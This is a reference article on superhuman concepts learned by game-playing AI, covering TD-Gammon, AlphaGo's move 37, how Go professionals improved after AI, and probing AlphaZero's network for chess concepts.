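# Superhuman concepts learned by game-playing and scientific AI systems

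## What counts as a superhuman concept

A superhuman concept is a reusable piece of knowledge that a machine has learned and uses, and that human experts lacked. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now beat the best human players of chess and Go, and predict the shapes of proteins that chemists had struggled for years to work out. In a few of these cases, the system seems to rely on an idea that people did not have. Researchers have tried to find such ideas inside the systems, check that they are real, and teach them to people.

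Superhuman performance alone does not prove that a superhuman concept exists, as an old chess table shows. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the outcome of every position in the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. He started from the positions the bishops' side has already won, marked every position one move away, and worked backwards until he could classify no more. The table covers about 121 million arrangements of the pieces. It overturned a verdict, dating from an 1851 handbook, that the knight's side could draw by reaching a certain corner formation. The bishops win even there, and the longest wins take 66 moves.

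No one playing this ending unaided does as well as someone who looks up the moves in Thompson's table. But the table has a separate entry for each position and nothing that links them, so it contains no concept that a player could apply from one position to another. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) described a project at the Turing Institute in Glasgow to develop software that would condense such tables into concepts and then teach those concepts to human experts.

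### Three sources of superhuman ability

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, lists three ways a machine may outdo people: it may compute more, reason in a new way over ideas people already have, or have knowledge that people do not yet have.

Thompson's table is pure computation. The early chess engines were largely computation too, since people supplied the chess knowledge and the engines' strength came from examining far more variations than any player can. Most of the "superhuman scientific powers" that King (2026) lists in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also come from speed and scale, such as searching more literature than a person could read or running simulations repeatedly without fatigue.

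The other two sources involve concepts. Schut and colleagues call both super-human knowledge, which is convenient but hides a difference that matters for teaching. An expert can learn a new way of weighing familiar ideas using the vocabulary she already has, but learning a new category may require a new word.

Schut and colleagues picture the problem as two overlapping circles, an image they credit to a 2022 talk by their co-author Been Kim. H is human knowledge and M is machine knowledge. The overlap, M∩H, contains shared ideas, such as the value of a queen in chess. H−M contains what only people have, and M−H, "machine minus human", contains what only the machine has, so any superhuman concept would lie in M−H. Schut and colleagues criticize interpretability, the field that tries to explain the inner workings of AI systems, for mostly trying to fit M into the overlap. Their best-known example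 from M−H is move 37, with which the program AlphaGo surprised the Go champion Lee Sedol.

The diagram simplifies in two ways. Schut and colleagues treat what a network represents and what it knows as the same thing, "roughly speaking", although a network can carry information that plays no part in its decisions. The boundary of H, human knowledge, is also unclear, because a beginner knows less than a grandmaster and grandmasters know things that nobody has written down. Showing that a concept lies outside H requires a proxy for it, such as a database of games between strong players, and a proxy can miss what players know but rarely get to use.

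### How researchers look for a concept in a network

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". "Knowledge" means that it helps to solve a task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, a person or an algorithm that has grasped what a beak is can use beaks to recognise birds.

In a modern system, researchers have to find such a unit in a neural network, which is a chain of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. A chess position goes in as a list of numbers, each layer turns the list it receives into another list, and the last list gives the answer. The lists in between are called activations. Training adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, to improve the answers.

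Researchers usually look for a concept as a direction in the space of activations. Suppose that a layer produces only three numbers, and that somebody has labelled four chess positions by whether White's king is exposed to attack. (The numbers are invented.)

| Position | Activations | King exposed? | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1, 2) | yes | 3 |
| B | (5, 0, 1) | yes | 5 |
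| C | (1, 3, 2) | no | −2 |
| D | (0, 2, 1) | no | −2 |

Subtracting the second number from the first separates the two groups. This subtraction is an inner product with the direction (1, −1, 0): for position A, 4×1 + 1×(−1) + 2×0 = 3. Exposed kings score above zero and safe kings below. This scoring rule is a probe, a simple model that predicts a chosen property from the activations. A fifth position with activations (3, 2, 5) scores 1, so the probe classifies its king as exposed. Real layers are far larger (the AlphaZero layer that Schut and colleagues mainly studied has 16,384 numbers), and a computer fits the direction. Schut and colleagues admit that assuming concepts lie along straight directions is a strong assumption, though considerable evidence supports it. Their method would miss a concept that the network encodes in some other way.

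A successful probe shows only that the information is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), grades claims about a network's features by strength and places the successful probe near the bottom. A claim near the top needs an intervention, which means changing the feature and measuring how the behaviour changes. In the toy example, a researcher could add three times the direction to the activations of position C, whose king is safe. The activations become (4, 0, 2), which scores 4, and the remaining layers then run as usual. If the program now uses a move to shelter a king that was never in danger, the direction matters to its play. If it chooses the same move as before, the probe may have found a direction that doesn't affect its play.

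Probes also need labels, which is their most serious limit for superhuman concepts. Somebody must be able to name the property in advance, and a property that people can name is already in H. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because they learn directions without being given meanings for them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to reconstruct the activations from a large set of directions, using only a few of them for any one input. The method also deals with overlap between directions, which occurs because networks can represent more features than a layer has numbers. When directions overlap, a reading along one picks up traces of another. If "open centre" lay along (1, 0, 0) in the toy example, every open centre would raise the exposed-king score.

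A person has to interpret each direction after a sparse autoencoder learns it, and it is easy to come up with a plausible description. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A feature that seems easy to interpret is therefore weak evidence of a concept until someone has intervened on it.

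In game programs, a policy network takes a position and proposes moves, each with a probability, and a value network estimates who will win from that position. AlphaZero combines both in a single network. Tree search builds a tree of moves and replies from the current position, mainly explores the branches that the policy and value estimates favour, and chooses the line that looks best after the search. AlphaGo and AlphaZero use a version called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). In self-play, the program learns by playing against itself and adjusting its weights to fit the results.

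A strong and surprising move may come entirely from the computation done in search, rather than from a concept the network has learned. A rough check is to turn off the search and see whether the network alone still ranks the move highly.

### Michie's grades and four tests

In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues restate in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner must also express what it has learned as symbols, such as rules a person can read. An ultra-strong learner must teach a person what it has learned, so that the person performs better than someone who studied the same data alone. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, puts AlphaGo in the weak grade, along with most of modern machine learning.

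The highest grade has the advantage that anyone can measure it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write it as a difference between two randomly chosen groups:

$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_h$$

Here $\tau_{ex}$ is the average score on new cases for people who studied the machine's explanation, and $\tau_h$ is the average for people who studied only examples. A machine qualifies if $\tau_{ex}$ is reliably higher than $\tau_h$. Muggleton and colleagues ran the first trial of this kind. Participants could not work out a relational rule from examples, but they applied it correctly after reading a definition produced by a rule-learning program.

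Later trials had less success. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that machine-made explanations of simple two-person games left people significantly worse off than unaided learners when the explanations were not easy to take in. In the 2025 trial, which taught people to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in a circuit, explanations written by language models gave no advantage over self-study, even though other language models had rated them above hand-written templates. Short explanations by human experts did help the participants who started out stronger. A failed lesson may therefore reflect a bad explanation, so it does not show that people cannot learn the idea.

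Michie's scale leaves out novelty. Ai and colleagues count among the earlier successes a system that helped people to rediscover merge sort, a sorting method that every computer scientist knows. Superhuman concepts need a wider set of questions, and four will serve here:

- Novelty. Did people lack the concept before the machine had it?
- Use. Does the machine's behaviour change when somebody changes the representation of the concept?
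- Transfer. Do people who study the concept do better on cases they have not seen?
- Generalisation. Does the concept hold in unusual cases, including ones far from the machine's training?

The field has no agreed standard for what counts as a superhuman concept. These four tests serve only to compare the cases in this reference, and a concept can pass some and fail others.

Thompson's chess table shows why transfer is not enough on its own. The endgame scholar A. J. Roycroft studied about a dozen full-length winning lines, most of them from the table, and then played ten positions against it without its help. He won eight and gave up on the other two after 70 and 69 moves. He played inefficiently, since the shortest possible wins added up to 38% of the moves he played. Still, he had learned to judge how far a win had progressed by counting the jumps the knight needed to get back to its refuge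 in the corner, as he explains in an account that Michie and Hayes-Michie append to their report. This concept was new and useful, but Roycroft came up with it himself, and the table did not contain it.

### TD-Gammon

Backgammon supplied an early case in which the machine does seem to have had the idea. TD-Gammon was a neural network that Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained by self-play in the early 1990s. As Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, the network took a board position and estimated the chances of each side winning a normal or a double game. The program scored the position after every legal move and played the one with the best estimate. After each step, training changed the weights $w$ by the rule

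$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

where $Y_t$ is the estimate at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is a small constant that sets the pace of learning. If the estimate rises from one step to the next, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the rule raises it. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the change in the weights that would raise the estimate at step $k$, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches positions further back. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of $Y_{t+1}$.

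The network began with random weights, and its first games ran to hundreds or thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit the opponent's exposed checkers and avoid exposing its own. It took tens of thousands of games to learn subtler judgements, such as that holding the 7 point (a spot just outside the home quarter of the board) helps early on but hurts once the other checkers are home. A network given only the raw board reached a strong intermediate level. The versions that impressed the experts also received features that Tesauro had designed by hand for an earlier program, so their M contained part of H from the start.

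TD-Gammon's strength cannot have come mainly from looking ahead. Because of the dice, backgammon has several hundred continuations per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess, and the program searched at most two turns deep. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. TD-Gammon was the reverse of Thompson's table, since the program as a whole was slightly weaker than the best people but some of its judgements were better than theirs.

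The best-known example is the opening in backgammon. For about 30 years, experts whose first roll was 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 almost always "slotted", moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point and risking a hit to build a strong position quickly. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favoured splitting the two rearmost checkers instead. A few top players won tournaments with the split, and by 1995 the slot had virtually disappeared from serious play. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, made a move that three expert commentators approved but TD-Gammon later rated as an error. According to Tesauro, this and similar results persuaded experts that the 17 point, a defensive post, was worth much more than they had thought.

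The case for the split's novelty is good, though it is new reasoning over known ideas. Any player could see that the split was a legal move, but experts had misjudged its worth. The evidence from rollouts is also partly circular, because TD-Gammon itself played each candidate position to the end thousands of times and averaged the results. A bias in its play could favour the moves it already chose. The tournament wins are stronger evidence, since human opponents were trying to beat the split.

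The evidence on use is weaker. The network's estimates determined its moves, but Tesauro did not isolate a representation of a concept such as the value of the 17 point and change it to see what happened. He inspected the weights of a network trained on the raw board and found spatial patterns that resembled features a human designer might build.

Experts adopted the program's plays, which is more evidence than most later cases have, but nobody ran a trial with a comparison group. Players could also memorise the best reply to three opening rolls without doing better on unseen positions. The revised view of the 17 point is closer to a general skill because players could apply it across many positions, but nobody measured its effect on their results.

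Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, analysed dozens of the program's games and called its positional judgement "far better than mine". He found it weaker where exact calculation matters, such as bringing the last checkers home past a point the opponent still holds. According to Tesauro, one reason its judgement generalised so widely is that the dice kept pushing it into positions it would not have sought out. Without dice, he warns, a program that learns by self-play may explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that looks sound because it never meets an opponent who plays differently. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

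## AlphaGo's move 37 and what Go players learned

Dice pushed TD-Gammon into unfamiliar positions. Go has no dice, so DeepMind, the London company that built the Go program AlphaGo, got variety from human games instead. According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), the company first trained a policy network to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server, then improved it through more than a million games of self-play. In those games, the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so strategies that worked only against the latest version were less likely to survive. The improved network then played itself 30 million more times, and DeepMind trained a value network to predict the winner from one position in each game.

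In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, then one of the best professionals, and won four of them.

### The shoulder hit

A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players learn early on to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo made one on the fifth line. A shoulder hit there lets the opponent take territory along the fourth line, which players had long thought was too much to give away.

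David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project and was in Seoul, said in a later interview that Go players suspected the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu, et al., 2026) reprints his account alongside a new one from Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the games to staff there, paused when he saw the move, and they spent the next hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's plan. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, and he lost the game. He said he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

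The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in March 2026 that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, still considers move 37 the defining moment of the match. According to the newspaper, the move first looked like a blunder but turned out to have decided the game. The move worked, but saying that it decided such a long game is a judgement made in hindsight.

DeepMind's engineers also looked up how likely a person was to play the move, and found an estimate of about 1 in 10,000. Dean points out that the number came from the imitation policy. It is therefore a network's estimate of how strong players on one server would play. Nobody counted how often professionals had played such a move, or had considered and rejected it.

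### How search can choose an unlikely move

AlphaGo used that same imitation policy to suggest moves to itself, so it may seem odd that it played one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The explanation lies in the rule that steers its tree search, which Silver and colleagues (2016) set out in the paper that introduced AlphaGo. The program runs many simulations from the current position. At each position $s$ along the way, a simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest total of

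$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result of the simulations that have taken the move so far, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). $P$, the prior, is the policy network's probability for the move. $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that took the move, the sum under the root is the number that took any move from $s$, and $c$ is a constant. The bonus $u$ is proportional to the prior and shrinks as more simulations take the move. If simulations keep taking other moves instead, $u$ slowly grows, because the total under the root increases while the move's own count stays the same.

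When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end. When its time is up, it plays the move its simulations visited most.

Suppose that a position has three moves, that $c$ is 5, and that an untried move starts with a $Q$ of 0. Move C is the strange one, with a prior of 1 in 10,000. (All the numbers are invented.) After 100 simulations the bonus for C is only 5 × 0.0001 × 10 = 0.005, and the search has no reason to look at it. After 40,000 simulations the picture is different:

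| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average result $Q$ | Bonus $u$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6000 | 30,000 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3999 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Before rounding, the totals for A and B are just under 0.1 and C's is exactly 0.1, so the next simulation tries C. If it returns a score of 0.30, C's bonus halves to 0.05 but its total rises to 0.35, so the search tries C again. If C's average then settles at 0.20, C stays well ahead of A and B and gets nearly every later simulation. By about 70,000 simulations, C has more visits than A, and the program plays it. If the first score had been −0.20, C's total would have dropped to −0.15, and the search would not have tried C again for more than a million simulations.

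The prior affects how soon the search examines a move, and the simulation results determine whether it keeps exploring that move. This search rule also leaves a weakness, which Lee may have found three days later.

### Lee's move 78

Lee won only the fourth game. On move 78 he wedged a white stone between AlphaGo's stones in the middle of the board, and the program began to play badly soon afterwards. Koreans still call it a "divine move", according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. DeepMind put the chance of a person playing it at about 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

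AlphaGo uses the same selection rule for its opponent's replies as for its own moves. It first tries a reply with a tiny prior probability only after spending a great many simulations on the position before it, and a position several moves down the tree receives only a fraction of the total. The collapse therefore probably happened because AlphaGo had hardly examined the wedge when it chose the moves leading up to it.

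Move 78 also weakens the usual argument that move 37 lay outside human knowledge because AlphaGo gave it a probability of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo gave Lee's wedge at move 78 the same probability, and Lee thought of it himself. A low prior means that a move is rare in the games the network learned from, not that people can't find it.

### A new concept or a long calculation

In the 2025 journal version of their study, Schut and colleagues call move 37 "an exceptionally strong, novel idea" and again use it as their example of machine-unique knowledge. Silver similarly says that the idea was not previously part of human knowledge of the game but now is.

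The imitation policy alone would almost never have picked the move, which suggests that AlphaGo found it through search. But AlphaGo also had a value network, which may have learned that positions with a strong centre are worth more than people thought. In that case, the search only had to reach the position after the shoulder hit for the value network to rate it highly. Alternatively, the value network may not have rated that position unusually highly, and AlphaGo may have chosen the move because the search found good continuations many moves deep. Both explanations fit the public evidence. DeepMind never released AlphaGo's networks, so outside researchers cannot test which is right by changing a representation and seeing how that affects the move.

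The distinction is less sharp in AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that learned without any human games. Its training adjusted the network to predict the moves that search had selected, then ran new searches with the improved network. A move that one version found only through search could be a later version's first suggestion. DeepMind reported that the finished network had a rating of about 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. No human player has been rated above 3,900, so AlphaGo Zero still needed search to play at a superhuman level.

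AlphaGo Zero's preferences in the corners look more like reusable units of knowledge than move 37 does, because they show up in game after game. Corner play in Go follows standard sequences called joseki, which players have refined over centuries. Over 40 days of training, Silver says, the program rediscovered the common human joseki and then dropped some of them for its own, which professionals now study and play. Facebook AI (2019) found similar evidence in ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source version of AlphaGo Zero. Its agreement with professionals' moves stopped rising within the first 10% of training, while its strength continued to grow. Most of ELF OpenGo's improvement came from playing differently from people, though that could mean many small corrections rather than any new idea.

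On this evidence, move 37 resembles the backgammon split. Players already knew the shoulder hit, but AlphaGo had a better estimate of its value on the fifth line, from an unknown mix of learned judgement and search. A later section discusses whether that amounts to understanding.

### Did professionals get better?

Go is one of the few fields in which researchers can measure what experts did before and after a superhuman program arrived. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) compares 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020 with the moves that Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, would have played. By Leela Zero's estimate, the player's chance of winning differed between the two moves by an average of 3.52 percentage points.

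The gap barely changed after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed markedly after Leela Zero came out in October 2017, but only over each player's first 50 moves. It did not narrow from the 51st move to the 140th.

Shin and colleagues attribute the timing to what the two programs let people see. AlphaGo's games showed only its moves, and professionals had to guess at the reasons. Leela Zero showed the moves it was considering, the chance of winning with each, and how it expected play to continue. To test this explanation, the researchers used South Korea's military service, which lasts 18 to 24 months. Players with access to the new programs improved, while players in the army showed no such trend. The comparison helps to rule out a general improvement in Go at the time, but soldiers also had little time to study and could play at most one tournament match a month. Their results were therefore noisier,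 and they would probably have fallen behind even with the software.

Karlsson, an essayist, doubts that the displayed reasoning caused the improvement. On the forums he looked at, players mostly used the software to find their mistakes. Quick, accurate correction is a good way to learn a skill, even for players who don't understand why the program prefers a move. The timing is also less clear than the 2021 paper suggests. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises a separate study by Choi and colleagues that dates the improvement from the release of a free engine in early 2017. Move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points, and younger players improved most.

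Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, widened the window to 71 years. They scored 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game, with a decision quality index:

$$\text{quality} = 100 - (Q_{\text{AI}} - Q_{\text{human}})$$

Here $Q$ is the program's estimate of the percentage chance of winning after a move. If the program's choice would give a player a 55% chance and the player's own choice gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. They also gave each game a novelty score, which is 60 minus the number of the first move that departs from every earlier game in the database. A game that first departs at move 7 scores 53.

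The quality of players' decisions rose significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Novel moves became more common and became associated with better play. The 2023 paper suggests that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore, and that this exploration improved their decisions.

The data are also consistent with professionals simply copying new moves from programs. The first professional to play such a move would score high on novelty, because no earlier human game contains it, and on quality, because the same program or one much like it rates the move. Novelty and quality would then rise together even if no player had explored anything.

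### The memorisation objection

The 2023 team found that the improvement persisted after a player departed from the program's first choice, after the game reached a position nobody had seen, and in the later part of the 60 moves. They argued that if players had simply memorised the programs' openings, the improvement should have disappeared in the first two cases and faded in the third.

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale thinks that these tests suit chess but miss how Go players use their memory. Go players memorise corner sequences, called joseki, rather than whole boards. The corners hardly affect one another in the opening, so two familiar corners can produce a board that has never occurred before. By move 21, about 99% of games have reached such a board. In one of the blogger's own games, the board was new from move 7, but every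 move up to move 36 was memorised for its own corner. Departing from the program's first choice also proves little, because an opening position often has more than ten moves that are almost equally good, and professionals know most of them.

I find that objection persuasive against the tests.

The critique by tuesdaybornwhale is weaker against the finding itself. The blogger says players improved only up to move 60, before the decisions that settle most games. But the 2021 paper counted each player's moves separately, so its first 50 moves per player cover roughly the first 100 of a game that lasts 216 on average. The blogger's appendix also asks why the worst errors fall between moves 30 and 60 if players have mostly memorised those moves. The same mistake explains this. When moves are counted across both players, those errors fall between about moves 60 and 120, in the middle game.

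The blogger also complains, correctly, that the index is far more sensitive to early mistakes than to late ones. On an empty board, one extra point of compensation for White raises its estimated chance of winning from 44% to 60%, while a one-point mistake late in a game that one side is clearly winning hardly moves the estimate. But this also means that professionals could have improved in the later stages without much effect on the index.

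Two analyses of centuries of games suggest that AI's effect on human play was modest. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, cite work that replayed 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement between the program and the players had been rising all along, and it rose steeply from 2017. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, mainly through the first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but its rate of change returned to its earlier level within a few years. No new family of openings appeared, whereas the 1930s had produced a burst of them. Beheim calls the effect of AI incremental and interprets the overlap between human and AI openings as a sign that people had already found most of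 what programs find on their own in the opening. But the first two moves are a coarse measure, and they would not show whether players had changed their evaluation of a fifth-line shoulder hit like move 37.

A proper test of transfer would give professionals unfamiliar positions and compare those who had trained with a program to those who had not. None of these studies did this. Some players suspect that the results would be unflattering. *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, warns that people who rely on AI never find out that they haven't understood.

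### Two stones against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series against KataGo, a leading open-source program, by two games to one. He started each game with two black stones already on the board, an advantage The Korea Times put at 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. He also had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Some headlines made the result sound like a reversal of 2016. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* leaves out the handicap, although the article explains the terms.

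He still lost the first game, after an unfamiliar approach in the corner gave him trouble and he lost the rest of his lead through a miscalculation. In the second game the players followed one of the long joseki that came into Go with AlphaGo. Its 53 moves settled roughly a quarter of the board in about five minutes, leaving KataGo less room to complicate the game. International Business Times reports that Shin Jin-seo steered the game into the sequence, while Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo started it and Shin Jin-seo followed it without a mistake.

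He had memorized that part, and it helped. The fight that followed was not in any joseki. On move 102 he could have connected his stones and waited. Instead he cut KataGo's large central group in two, although fighting lowered his chances by KataGo's calculations. He won by 4.5 points, and took the third game by 11.5.

Set against a head start of 18.5 points, those margins mean that KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. A player with a comfortable lead will often give up points for safety, so the figures overstate the difference in skill, but they give no reason to think he would have won on even terms. (Other people have beaten KataGo without a handicap by exploiting a blind spot, which a later section describes.)

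Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, said that without ten years of training with AI, winning would have been difficult even with three handicap stones. He may be right, but there is no series from 2016 to compare the match with. Shin Jin-seo was more careful, saying before the match that he had never beaten a program this strong in practice, even with two stones. After winning, he said he still could not be confident of doing so consistently.

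## How chess concepts were extracted from AlphaZero

DeepMind researchers have studied the internals of AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely through self-play. One team searched its network for concepts that chess players already know, and a later team, with several of the same members, searched for concepts that were new to them.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched AlphaZero for familiar chess concepts. To train probes, they needed a formula for each concept. Many came from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with hand-written functions that score a position for features such as material (the worth of the pieces left on the board), king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The team also used 116 functions of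 its own. One of the simplest gives 1 if the player to move has bishops on both colours of square, and 0 otherwise.

The team drew positions from 100,000 games in the ChessBase archive, ran them through AlphaZero's network and trained a probe to predict each concept from the activations. They repeated this at every depth of the network, whose main part is a stack of 20 blocks, and for copies saved at many points during a million training steps. This showed where in the network, and when in training, a probe could predict each concept. Accuracy was usually low when a probe worked from the raw board or from an untrained network, so the information that probes found in the trained network came largely from training.

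For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about step 32,000, roughly 3% of the way through training, and then rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues also tried to use the concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Material and space had a measurable influence on that estimate by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility followed after step 8,000, and their influence grew substantially from step 32,000. By step 128,000, the network's relative values for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens were close to the ones beginners learn.

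Kramnik reached similar conclusions by studying games between copies of the program saved at training steps 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000, before he had seen the other results. He thought the earliest copy had only a crude understanding of material, and it lost all 100 of its games against the copy from step 32,000. In his view, the main advance by step 64,000 was a better understanding of king safety.

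Stockfish's "imbalance" score rates each side's combination of pieces. Probes could read this score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the end of the main stack, and it had almost no influence on the network's estimate of who would win. The network apparently computes something like imbalance at an intermediate stage but doesn't use it directly to judge the position.

The study also found that AlphaZero can learn different opening preferences in different training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, many experts consider moving a knight to f6 and moving a pawn to a6 equally good replies for Black. The team trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. Two of the networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move more than 85%. A preference that looks like insight in one network may therefore be a product of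 chance in training.

### Where probing runs out

A probe can only find concepts that someone has already written a formula for, and McGrath and colleagues' results suggest that this leaves out some of what AlphaZero computes. Probe accuracy typically stopped rising by about the tenth of the network's 20 blocks, so the later blocks must be choosing a move or computing something that was not among the concepts tested. Some human formulas also fitted less well as the program got stronger. For example, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

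To look beyond their list, they tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels and breaks activations into patterns that add up to the original. Some of the patterns matched ideas people would recognise, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different kind of network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien representations", but low accuracy on human concepts does not show that non-human concepts have replaced them. The deeper layers have to produce a move, and they may drop information that is no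 longer needed, as AlphaZero seems to do with imbalance.

### Starting from a disagreement

Schut and colleagues began with AlphaZero's behaviour instead of a list of concepts. They took two versions of the program from late in training that were 75 points apart on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Under the standard formula, the stronger version should score about 0.61 points per game against the weaker one, counting a draw as half a point, although the 2023 preprint gives 0.68. They then searched AlphaZero's games for positions where the two versions preferred different moves. According to the preprint, they found 3,974 such positions in 1,308 games.

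The differences between the two versions must have developed late in training, long after the network had learned what a queen is worth. The positions where they choose different moves are therefore a sensible place to look for advanced ideas. Some of these positions may not involve one, because networks can also choose different moves that are equally good, as they did in the Ruy Lopez.

For each position, the researchers ran AlphaZero's tree search and recorded the line (a sequence of moves and replies) that the program judged best, along with lines that the search had explored and rated lower. They discarded pairs of lines whose value estimates and visit counts were too similar, since AlphaZero might have chosen between them more or less at random. They then looked for a direction in the activations that distinguished the chosen line from the rejected ones. *Unsupervised methods for concept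 discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on LessWrong, compares this to work on language models that finds directions by contrasting pairs of inputs.

Schut and colleagues call an idea found this way a dynamic concept because it concerns how a position develops over several moves. McGrath and colleagues had probed single positions and excluded search.

### The sparsest direction that separates the lines

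Let $z_t^{+}$ be the activations at step $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ the activations at the same step of a rejected line that branches off at step $j$. The method looks for a vector $v$ that solves

$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_{t,j}^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le \tilde T$$

$T$ is the length of the line and $\tilde T$, usually $T-5$, is the last step at which the method looks for an alternative. The constraints require the chosen line to score at least as high as each rejected line at every step. $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. Minimising it pushes most entries to zero, which implements the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

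Suppose that a layer produces only three numbers and that AlphaZero has considered the following lines. (The numbers are invented.)

| Line | Activations after move 1 | Activations after move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (2, 1, 4) | (3, 1, 5) |
| Rejected A | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 2) |
| Rejected B, which branches off after move 1 | same as the chosen line | (2, 1, 6) |

A vector of zeros satisfies the formula as written, but it is useless because it gives every line the same score. The example therefore requires the chosen line to score at least 1 higher wherever the lines differ.

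If line A is the only rejected line, the best solution is (0, 0, 0.5), which halves the third number and ignores the others. The chosen line then scores 2 and 2.5, while line A scores 1 both times. The vector (1, 0, 0) would also separate them, but it is a worse solution because its entries add up to 1 instead of 0.5.

Line B's third number after move 2 is 6, higher than the chosen line's 5, so whatever the third number measures cannot be why AlphaZero preferred the chosen line. The best solution is now (1, 0, 0), which scores the chosen line above line A by 2 to 1 and then 3 to 1, and above line B by 3 to 2. Schut and colleagues use several rejected lines because each one eliminates directions that had separated the earlier lines by accident.

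When a plan is good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality so that the chosen line must score lower. This only flips the sign of the solution, so the mathematics alone does not distinguish a plan to gain something from a plan to avoid its opposite.

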